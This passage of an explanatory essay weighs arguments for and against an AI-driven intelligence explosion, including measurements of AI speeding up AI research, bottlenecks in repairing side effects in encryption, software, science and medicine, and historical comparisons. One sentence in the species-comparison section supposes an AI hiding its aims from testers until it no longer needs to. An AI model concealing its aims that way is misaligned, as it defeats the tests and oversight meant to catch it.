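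The exact value of *r* matters less at first than one might expect. If the first doubling takes a year, capability grows about a thousandfold in 7.5 years when *r* is 1.1, in 10 years when it is 1, and in 14 years when it is 0.9. Only the first curve ever reaches infinity, after about 15 years, but people living through the early years could easily mistake one curve for another. Ord therefore warns that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether an explosion is under way.

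### Why no explosion would follow the curve to the end

These equations treat progress as continuous, but each AI has to design, train and test the next before the next can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If each generation takes a year, capability never reaches infinity, whether each generation doubles the capability of the last or squares it. With squaring, capability that started at 2 would be a 309-digit number after ten years, but still finite. If generations instead take 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years, capability reaches infinity within two years even if each generation adds only a single point. The speed at which the generation time shrinks matters most. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years shrink too slowly for capability to reach infinity in a finite time, because their total grows without limit. The first 10,000 such generations would take nearly ten years.

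In practice, generation times can't shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. Speeding up the quick steps would soon stop helping if the slow ones stayed the same.

Capability may also have a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data also have limits, which could stop an intelligence explosion well before it produced a perfect reasoner. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. A model that predicts infinite capability by a certain date is useful mainly for showing that some factor it leaves out must take over before then.

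A measurement can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, and then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes has become infinite, but reliability has only risen from 99% to 100%. The AI might still be bad at other kinds of work.

Ord expects a real explosion, if one happens, to go through phases. Growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue at a much faster exponential rate once that time could shrink no further, and finally level off. If each generation doubled capability and the generation time fell from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 before staying at one month, the first four doublings would take just under two years. Capability would grow about 4,000-fold in the following year, unless it reached a ceiling first.

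The mathematics counts against a literal singularity but not against a sudden break. Ord himself warns that AI progress could be dangerously fast even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve. He also fears that bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

### Problems that need more than thinking

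Kelly's second objection doesn't depend on curves. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. That takes experiments, and a more intelligent experimenter can't make living cells work faster. Similarly, physicists a thousand times more intelligent than ours would still need a particle collider.

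*Think Twice* (2013), a reply on the blog What Is Future, accepts that experiments are necessary but suggests getting results sooner by running them faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and by choosing better ones. It points out that the Second World War produced radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within about six years, with no change in the laws of nature. It also notes that ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon but apparently never thought of making one, so the lack of an idea can delay a discovery.

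Both sides are partly right. Suppose a researcher needs ten three-year experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. They will take 30 years however many laboratories are available. A better researcher who needs only two of them will finish in six years. Greater intelligence can save years in this way, but it can't get the time below three years unless a simulation or a quicker test can replace the experiment. Amodei's hope that people will live to 150 is an extreme case of this problem, since nobody can confirm within a decade that a treatment works that well.

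Kelly's objection is weakest in fields that need no laboratory. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude only a day after its release, because computers could check every step without physical experiments. AI research falls in between, because it requires experiments, but most run on computers and many finish in hours or weeks. Kelly's charge of "thinkism" could therefore be a poor objection to rapid progress in AI and still a good one to rapid progress in medicine.

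### From invention to diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this point to society as a whole. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, and predict that its biggest economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish four stages:

- *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
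- *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods.
- *Adoption* is a person's or company's decision to use a product.
- *Diffusion* is the wider process by which its use spreads through society.

A breakthrough in the laboratory doesn't cause an equally quick change outside it, because each stage between invention and widespread use can only go so fast. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

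Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected any "fast takeoff" in AI's abilities, and thought superintelligence, as usually described, was incoherent. Their emphasis has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to found an organisation that will measure it. They still think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

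The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve them. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously. In medicine, such a person would agree that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, may be what holds up new cures, and would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

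An important weakness of the bottleneck view as a forecast is that bottlenecks can widen. AI could spread much faster than electricity did if governments approve treatments based on computer simulations, or if companies that run mostly on AI replace those that adopt it slowly. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, while hundreds of millions of people can use a new AI model on the day of its release. But the larger effects probably depend on reorganising institutions such as hospitals around AI, which is much harder than using a chatbot.

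Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If AI can write and test code but can't yet decide which questions are worth asking, people will remain the bottleneck in the cycle of self-improvement that is supposed to lead to an intelligence explosion.

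### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best measurement so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

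METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR bases this estimate largely on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

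The interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice that pace.

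Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

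Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds matters a great deal. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years if the speed doubled once and then held steady, but two and a half if it doubled again every year. Both possibilities are consistent with a measurement showing only that progress is about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against Thorstad for the next year or so, though outsiders can't check it properly while the key data remain secret. It is also weak evidence on whether growth could continue until AI was a thousand times more capable.

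Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October 2026, when it reported no significant speed-up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. When one model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

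These statements may not conflict, since AI could have become more useful to DeepMind after the company collected the data for its report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement. Together, both companies' results suggest that AI is probably speeding up research moderately at one leading company, but the size of the effect elsewhere is unclear.

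### Which sceptical claims have held up

Kelly's "not much" is now a poor description of what very capable AI does for mathematics and programming. Modis's ceilings on computing were too low. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is still reasonable, but the evidence now includes more than one remark about Turing and a misreading of Moore's law. Anyone who says that AI can't meaningfully speed up AI research now has to give a reason to discount METR's findings.

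But nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling in the speed of progress falls far short of the growth that Thorstad rejects. His points about bottlenecks and physical limits apply fully to anyone who extends the curve through many more doublings. Ord's argument about generation time makes a literal singularity even less likely. Kelly is still right about experiments on living things. The view that social bottlenecks will slow change is the least weakened, because proofs and test scores don't show how quickly hospitals or governments can change.

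The most likely break is therefore uneven, with AI's abilities improving very fast by historical standards and most institutions following more slowly. This delay is less reassuring than it seems, because many of the bottlenecks that cause it are safeguards, such as clinical trials, professional licences and safety inspections, which mainly slow down the people who respect them. A criminal can use a new AI system to attack a hospital's computers immediately, while the hospital may need years of testing before it can rely on the same system.

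## Can AI repair problems as fast as it causes them?

When things are steady, the number of unsolved problems at any time is roughly the number that appear each year multiplied by the average number of years they last. This is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. For example, if ten problems appear each year and each lasts 20 years, the unsolved problems at any time are those that appeared in the previous 20 years, so there are 200 of them.

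Suppose new technologies cause 10 problems a year and people take 20 years to solve each one. At any time, about 200 problems would be unsolved. If AI raised the rate to 40 new problems a year but people solved each in 5 years, there would still be about 200. If each took 10 years, there would be about 400, even though repairs had become twice as fast.

The count leaves out how bad each problem is, so human extinction would count as one problem. Suppose 39 of a year's 40 new problems each harm a thousand people for one year, and the other harms a million people for 30 years. The average repair time is only about 1.7 years, but one problem causes more than 99% of the harm. The law also gives no finite answer if some problems are permanent. If one problem in 20 is never solved, 40 new problems a year add two permanent ones, however quickly people solve the rest.

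The number of unsolved problems also rises slowly when new problems start appearing faster. If each problem takes 20 years to repair and the number of new problems jumps from ten a year to forty, the total will eventually rise from 200 to 800, but after five years it will be only 350. Chatbots have been popular for about four years, so a tolerable number of problems today is weak evidence that repairs are keeping up.

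Repair time can depend on how many problems arrive, because the same people often have to handle all of them. In the simplest model of a queue, problems arrive at random and one team works through them. The average problem then takes 1/(μ − λ) years to solve, including the wait, where μ is the number the team could solve in a year if it were always busy and λ is the average number that arrive in a year. If the team can solve 50 a year, the average problem takes about five weeks when 40 arrive, ten weeks when 45 arrive and a year when 49 arrive. At 50, the queue grows without limit. But if AI doubled both the team's capacity and the arrivals, from 50 and 40 to 100 and 80, the average problem would take half as long and the average queue would stay the same length.

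Nobody has measured how fast AI as a whole causes or repairs problems. In several fields, though, side effects have appeared and people have started to repair them.

### Encryption

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by forcing an eavesdropper to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An AI that is very good at mathematics may find a quick solution. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws were already in the mathematics, and AI made them findable. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote US agencies saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

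The remedy existed before the problem because cryptographers had been preparing for a different threat. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the main methods of public-key encryption. Nobody has built one large enough, but cryptographers spent years developing replacements, and the US standards agency, NIST, published the first standards for them in 2024. These "post-quantum" methods rely on different mathematics and, by luck, don't share the newly found weaknesses.

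The replacements may have weaknesses too. In late November, Anthropic published a separate attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack needs vastly more computation against those standards than the best earlier attacks, but that somebody will probably improve it soon. The panel recommends combining methods based on different mathematics. After assessing the results, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up the switch.

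The remedy already exists, so nearly all of the repair time goes to installing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, but most organisations have less money and fewer experts. Government agencies are due to phase out RSA, an older encryption method, by 2030. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency's queue would be in much better shape if the agency had not recently lost staff. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded laboratories, and that official secrecy about the weaknesses is causing panic, which makes upgrades more expensive.

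Part of the harm is irreversible. In an advisory reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Suppose a medical record must stay private for 20 years, and the hospital holding it needs three years to switch to new encryption. If attackers learn to break the old encryption five years from now, the hospital will have switched two years early, but anyone who copied the record today will be able to read it 15 years too soon.

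People foresaw the general danger. A 2018 report by researchers from several universities and institutes, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more effective. More warnings followed in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.

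Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that the perfect time for AI to get good at breaking encryption is when everyone is changing it anyway. Weak candidates can fail before anyone relies on them, as HAWK did. This argument is strongest for systems still being designed and weaker for those already in use, such as equipment a hospital installed ten years ago.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the real measure of readiness is agility, the ability to replace algorithms easily. This follows Collingridge's older advice to choose technology that is easy to correct, which makes sense even for someone who can't predict which algorithm will fail next.

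### Software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Doubling it took ten months. The average active developer proposed 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI but can't tell how much of the rest it caused.

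The share of changes that developers later reversed did not go up, which is encouraging. But Little's law depends on the number of faults, not the share, and reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their previous level. To keep the same number of these faults open per developer, the company would have to fix each one in about 71% of the time it used to take.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped largely by giving the work to AI. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

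So AI relieved the bottleneck it had created, at least in the sense that the code was released. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss outages and code that slowly becomes impossible to maintain. A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), does not support the idea that AI review removes the extra burden. Its evidence is only correlational, however, and interviews suggested that overloaded teams may be more likely to turn to AI reviewers.

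In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Adopting the full range of AI tools increased saved code changes by 180%, but projects by 50% and finished releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks such as reviewing. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, a measure of how easily more of one makes up for less of the other, at 0.25. With equal weights on the two, which is only an illustration, the standard formula is

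output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what the AI-assisted stage produces and *H* is the human effort that follows, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Raising *A* without limit raises output by only 26%. An AI that wrote infinitely fast would therefore be hardly more useful than one that wrote twice as fast, unless it also took over some of the human's work.

This bottleneck also slows harm. If a company releases 30% more software, its customers probably encounter about 30% more new faults, even if the amount of code its programmers wrote grew by much more. A company that removes the bottleneck by dropping human review will release both improvements and faults faster.

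Four decades before companies adopted AI coding tools, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a job leaves people to supervise the machine, which they do badly, and to handle whatever it can't.

### Science and peer review

Scientists report a similar shift. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The seven-hour figure may be generous, because the scientists estimated their own savings and two of the three organisations behind the study, Google and Google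 DeepMind, sell AI. The finding about backlogs is perhaps more credible because it is less flattering to AI.

A scientist with thirty untested ideas is better off than one with none, but a proposed cure for a side effect has to be tested before anyone knows it works. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will still test ten when AI triples the supply, though it gains if AI helps it choose better ones to test. If the share of tested ideas that work rises from one in twenty to one in five, the laboratory will find two working ideas a year instead of one every two years.

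Journals and conferences have to check the results. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 in November 2026.

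The committee's experimental rules allow each author at most five submissions, which are made public under the authors' names. An author of each paper must also make a video explaining it. Submissions doubled despite these rules, though there might have been even more without them.

Thinking of this did not require a superintelligence. Making a video takes an hour or two for somebody who understands the proof and much longer for somebody who doesn't, so this puts some of the burden back on the people who create it. The committee could also act quickly because it decides what the conference accepts and starts again every year. The rules may have a side effect too, since reviewers who know the authors' names may judge famous authors less strictly.

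People have long worried about worthless machine-written papers. In 2005, a conference accepted a paper of computer-generated nonsense that three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had submitted as a prank. Far fewer people seem to have expected the stranger problem of correct papers that their own authors don't understand.

### Companions

A harm is hard to repair when nobody knows whether it exists. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) reports a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship.

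This is only a correlation, and it could arise even if AI companions were harmless or even helpful. Suppose a fifth of young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and 29% of the others use AI companions. About a third of all young people would then use one, as in the survey, and 30% of users would be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users, even though AI had made nobody lonely.

To find out whether AI companions cause loneliness, researchers would have to assign people at random to use one or do without, then follow them for long enough to see whether their friendships changed. That could take years, and the companions would keep changing in the meantime. Parents have to decide whether to let their children use companions before there are results. If companions do turn out to cause loneliness, the side effect will have been foreseen, because the sociologist Sherry Turkle warned in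 *Alone Together* (2011) that people would accept machines as substitutes for each other. Her warning came more than a decade before most users of AI companions first tried a chatbot.

### Antibiotics

AI could also help solve older problems faster. Resistance to penicillin and later antibiotics is a good test because people have been trying to solve it for eighty years. In 2025, researchers at MIT used generative AI to design two new compounds. In mice, one treated drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other treated MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. Neither has yet gone through the large human trials required for approval.

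AI-designed phages, viruses that infect and kill bacteria, have reached a patient sooner. In October 2026, the start-up Radical Numerics (2026) reported that one person had received phages designed by its Omnii-1 model. The patient was infected with a strain of *E. coli* that had resisted both antibiotics and the available phages, according to Bender's *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (2026). The new phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. But the company has not disclosed whether they helped the patient, as EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) points out. Even a full recovery would be weak evidence that the phages worked, because the patient might have recovered for some other reason.

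Bacteria evolve resistance to phages, as they do to antibiotics, but a designer can change a phage in response. If bacteria take two years to become resistant and a new phage takes two months to develop, doctors could stay ahead indefinitely. But a normal trial tests one fixed product on many patients, and a phage made for one person's infection is a new product each time. Regulators would have to find a way to approve the design method instead of each phage.

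A good drug can also fail commercially. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic against resistant infections in 2018 and went bankrupt in 2019. Doctors save new antibiotics for patients who have no alternative, which helps keep the drugs effective but limits sales. Britain has tried paying companies a fixed yearly fee for certain antibiotics, regardless of how much its doctors use. AI could make such drugs cheaper to discover, but somebody would still have to pay for trials and continued manufacturing.

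### What holds repairs up

In most of these cases, a lack of intelligence isn't the main obstacle. The new encryption exists, but people still have to install it. Scientists have more ideas than they can test. More intelligence would help most in designing antibiotics, but the drugs would still need trials and funding afterwards. These cases favour the bottleneck view over the stronger forms of the repair argument, at least for now.

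These delays can be shortened, however. The replacement algorithms became no easier to adopt in late 2026, yet Anthropic and OpenAI cut years from their schedules once they knew about the weaknesses. The old schedules must have reflected priorities at least as much as technical difficulty. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies promised to help others switch, which should be a considerable help to organisations that buy software from those companies.

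AI can also do some of the slow work. Much of the labour in replacing encryption is finding every place where an old system uses it, and a coding agent can run that search all night. The companies that warned of attacks in August also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises managers to look for the steps where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. If they follow this advice, the gap between 180% and 30% should shrink.

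Some delays would be much harder to remove. Drug trials would still have to wait for slow harms to appear, and conflicts over money have no natural time limit. A government could change how it pays for antibiotics in one budget or spend thirty years arguing about it.

AI seems most likely to repair problems as fast as it causes them in fields such as software, where a computer can make a repair and check most of it. It seems least likely to keep up where people must wait to see effects on health or friendships, or where those who could fix a problem would lose by doing so. Nobody can yet say whether the total number of unsolved problems across these fields is rising.

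### Buying time

Developers can also try to slow the arrival of new problems while people work on existing ones. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

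In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the training run can start with better methods, and because the delay does not stop Anthropic's rivals.

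The six weeks could still help Anthropic's own security staff if they use the time to fix something before a more capable model exists. The pause on releases may do more against misuse, because criminals can't use a model they can't access. But two or three days would make no difference to a hospital that needs three years to replace its encryption. The hospital depends much more on how long the attack stays secret.

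According to Soghoian, the NSA has tried to protect that secrecy by imposing a halt on AI cryptography research at the labs and proposing rules for future work. He thinks telling the labs to stop is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for a similar view, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. If a foreign laboratory is a year behind, the hospital has about a year before that laboratory finds the weakness, and halting American research would not give the hospital more time.

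## Is history a reliable guide to advanced AI?

Nobody has measured whether AI's problems are arising faster than people can fix them, so both critics and believers rely on comparisons with the past. Such comparisons can be more accurate than expert judgement. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members' estimates of how much longer they needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a teammate who knew of many similar projects how those had gone. The teammate said that about 40% of the teams had never finished, and that he couldn't think of one that had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

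The team's estimates came from an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case itself, such as how many chapters were left. The colleague's figures gave an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Newitz takes the outside view of AI, while Good takes the inside view when he describes machines that design better machines.

Other textbook teams were obviously the right comparison for Kahneman's colleague to use. The set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one is called its *reference class*, and most events belong to several. A 70-year-old smoker who runs marathons can be grouped with old people, smokers or very fit people, and the chance of living to 80 is different in each group. People who forecast AI from history disagree mostly about which past cases to use.

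### Electricity and the internet

Critics usually compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which people use across the whole economy and build on to make further inventions. If AI is like these, it will take decades to change most people's lives, and it will bring large gains but also do serious harm along the way. The best-known version of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", though Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

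Historians have closely studied a fair number of transformative technologies, which makes them useful for comparison, but none of these technologies could do research. Electric light let scientists work later and computers did their calculations, but people still came up with the ideas. If AI takes over that work too, the pace at which earlier technologies improved may be a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. History is a better guide to how new ideas are put into practice, since hospitals and governments will still have to change how they work, whether the ideas come from people or AI.

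### Farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson prefers two much bigger comparisons. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides economic history into eras, each with a fairly steady doubling time for the economy. For hunter-gatherers, he uses population as a stand-in for output.

| Era | Time to double | Doublings so far | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
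| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 | Not given |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 | About 60 times |

If a third change sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The article gives a shorter range, from a week to a month, which is close to the range you get by starting from the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson had estimated elsewhere for a fully industrial economy. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

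Hanson thinks only a change that affects nearly everything could do this. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheap machines that could replace human workers would qualify, while a revolution in manufacturing alone would not. He expected such machines to be computer copies of human brains rather than anything like today's AI, but the argument requires only that they do most mental work as well as people and cost little to copy.

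The forecast is less certain than it looks, because two models that fit the data almost equally well give very different results. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits both to the same 54 estimates of past output. The model Hanson preferred lets one era blend into the next. It misses the data by 1.7% on average and gives a doubling time in the next era of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The other model adds up four exponential curves, misses by 1.8%, and allows anything from 18 days to four years. An economy that doubled every four years would grow by about 19% a year, which would be astonishing but would leave people far more time to react than one that doubled every few weeks.

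The preferred model also implied that the change should have come in 1976 or 1996, if the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as either of the earlier ones. Hanson later forecast, in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, that it could take another century or so. He has also said on the same blog that the magazine made his opening too bold, and that his own draft said only that the change "may" come.

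Two changes of era are a tiny sample, and much of the evidence about the first is guesswork about prehistoric populations. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth, conceded that the data are so bad that complex mathematics may add little to ordinary argument. Growth over the last half-century has also fallen far behind the long-run trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*. This slowdown doesn't settle the matter, because earlier ones each ended in a burst of innovation, as an analysis for Open Philanthropy points out.

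Hanson's comparison does not support a strict utopia. He expects the owners of land and machines to become extremely rich, while wages could fall too low for most people to live on. The two earlier changes were also hard on ordinary people. Farming left many of them less healthy for thousands of years, and British wages hardly rose during the first sixty years of industry. Critics could therefore base the side-effects argument on farming and industry instead of penicillin. They would have only two cases, but both are much closer in size to the change that believers in a singularity expect.

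The comparison does not show how long the harm would last. Suppose people today take 30 years to fix a social problem, and the economy doubles twice in that time. If repairs sped up in step with growth, fixing the same problem would take two months in an economy that doubled monthly. If repairs still took 30 years, that economy would double 360 times before people fixed the problem.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long argument over this use of history. Yudkowsky objected that human brains of much the same design had produced all the growth in the historical record, so the record can't show what happens when the design itself improves. Hanson distrusted theories that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to doubt any particular doubling time, but a weaker reason to prefer his own forecast, since there is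 even less evidence about brains that redesign themselves.

### A more capable species

Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman minds with the arrival of humans, which some people who fear extinction consider the most relevant precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the study's worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. For example, large mammals disappeared from most continents after people spread around the world. If this comparison holds, humanity will be in serious danger as soon as AI becomes much more capable than we are, even if the AI does not aim to harm anyone.

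Humans harmed many species, but they were the only newcomer, so their spread is closer to a single case than to hundreds. The results were also mixed. Mammoths died out, rats thrived, and there are now far more chickens than there would be if humans had never existed, though many live in poor conditions. Africa kept more of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did, possibly because they had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt. If so, even this comparison suggests that a gradual arrival is less dangerous.

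The animals also had no say in what humans were like, whereas people choose how to train an AI and can test it before release. This difference is important if the tests work, but if an AI can hide its aims until it no longer needs to, our position is more like the mammoth's. How well the species comparison fits depends on whether people can control what they build, so the comparison can't replace an inside view of AI.

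### Prophecies that failed

People have long predicted the end of the world, and so far they have been wrong. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls an English archbishop who announced in 1014, while Vikings were overrunning the country, that the world was "nearing the end". Kahn uses the same kind of history against Musk's promise of a world without money. On this view, forecasts that AI will bring paradise or doom repeat an old mistake.

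The list is good evidence that people enjoy such predictions and make them too easily, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The archbishop expected divine punishment, so his mistake isn't evidence about what machines can do. Any list of past extinction predictions would also contain only failures, whether the danger was large or small, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

Confident predictions that nothing much will happen have failed too. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist David Friedman responds to a scholar who put human-level AI "somewhere between a century and infinity away". He says that before AlphaGo became the world's strongest Go player, most people in the field thought such a program was at least five to ten years off. He also recalls Paul Ehrlich's prediction that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. That prediction fitted the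 consensus of the time, but extreme poverty fell steeply and poor countries had more food per person. Friedman concludes that a confident forecast about AI a century ahead is worth almost nothing. These failed predictions are a reason for everyone to be less confident, including people who expect AI to be ordinary.

| Comparison | Cases | What it suggests about speed | What it suggests about the outcome |
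|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Perhaps a few dozen | Decades | Large gains and serious side effects |
| Farming and industry | Two | An economy that doubles in weeks, months or a few years | Enormous output, but possible losses for ordinary people |
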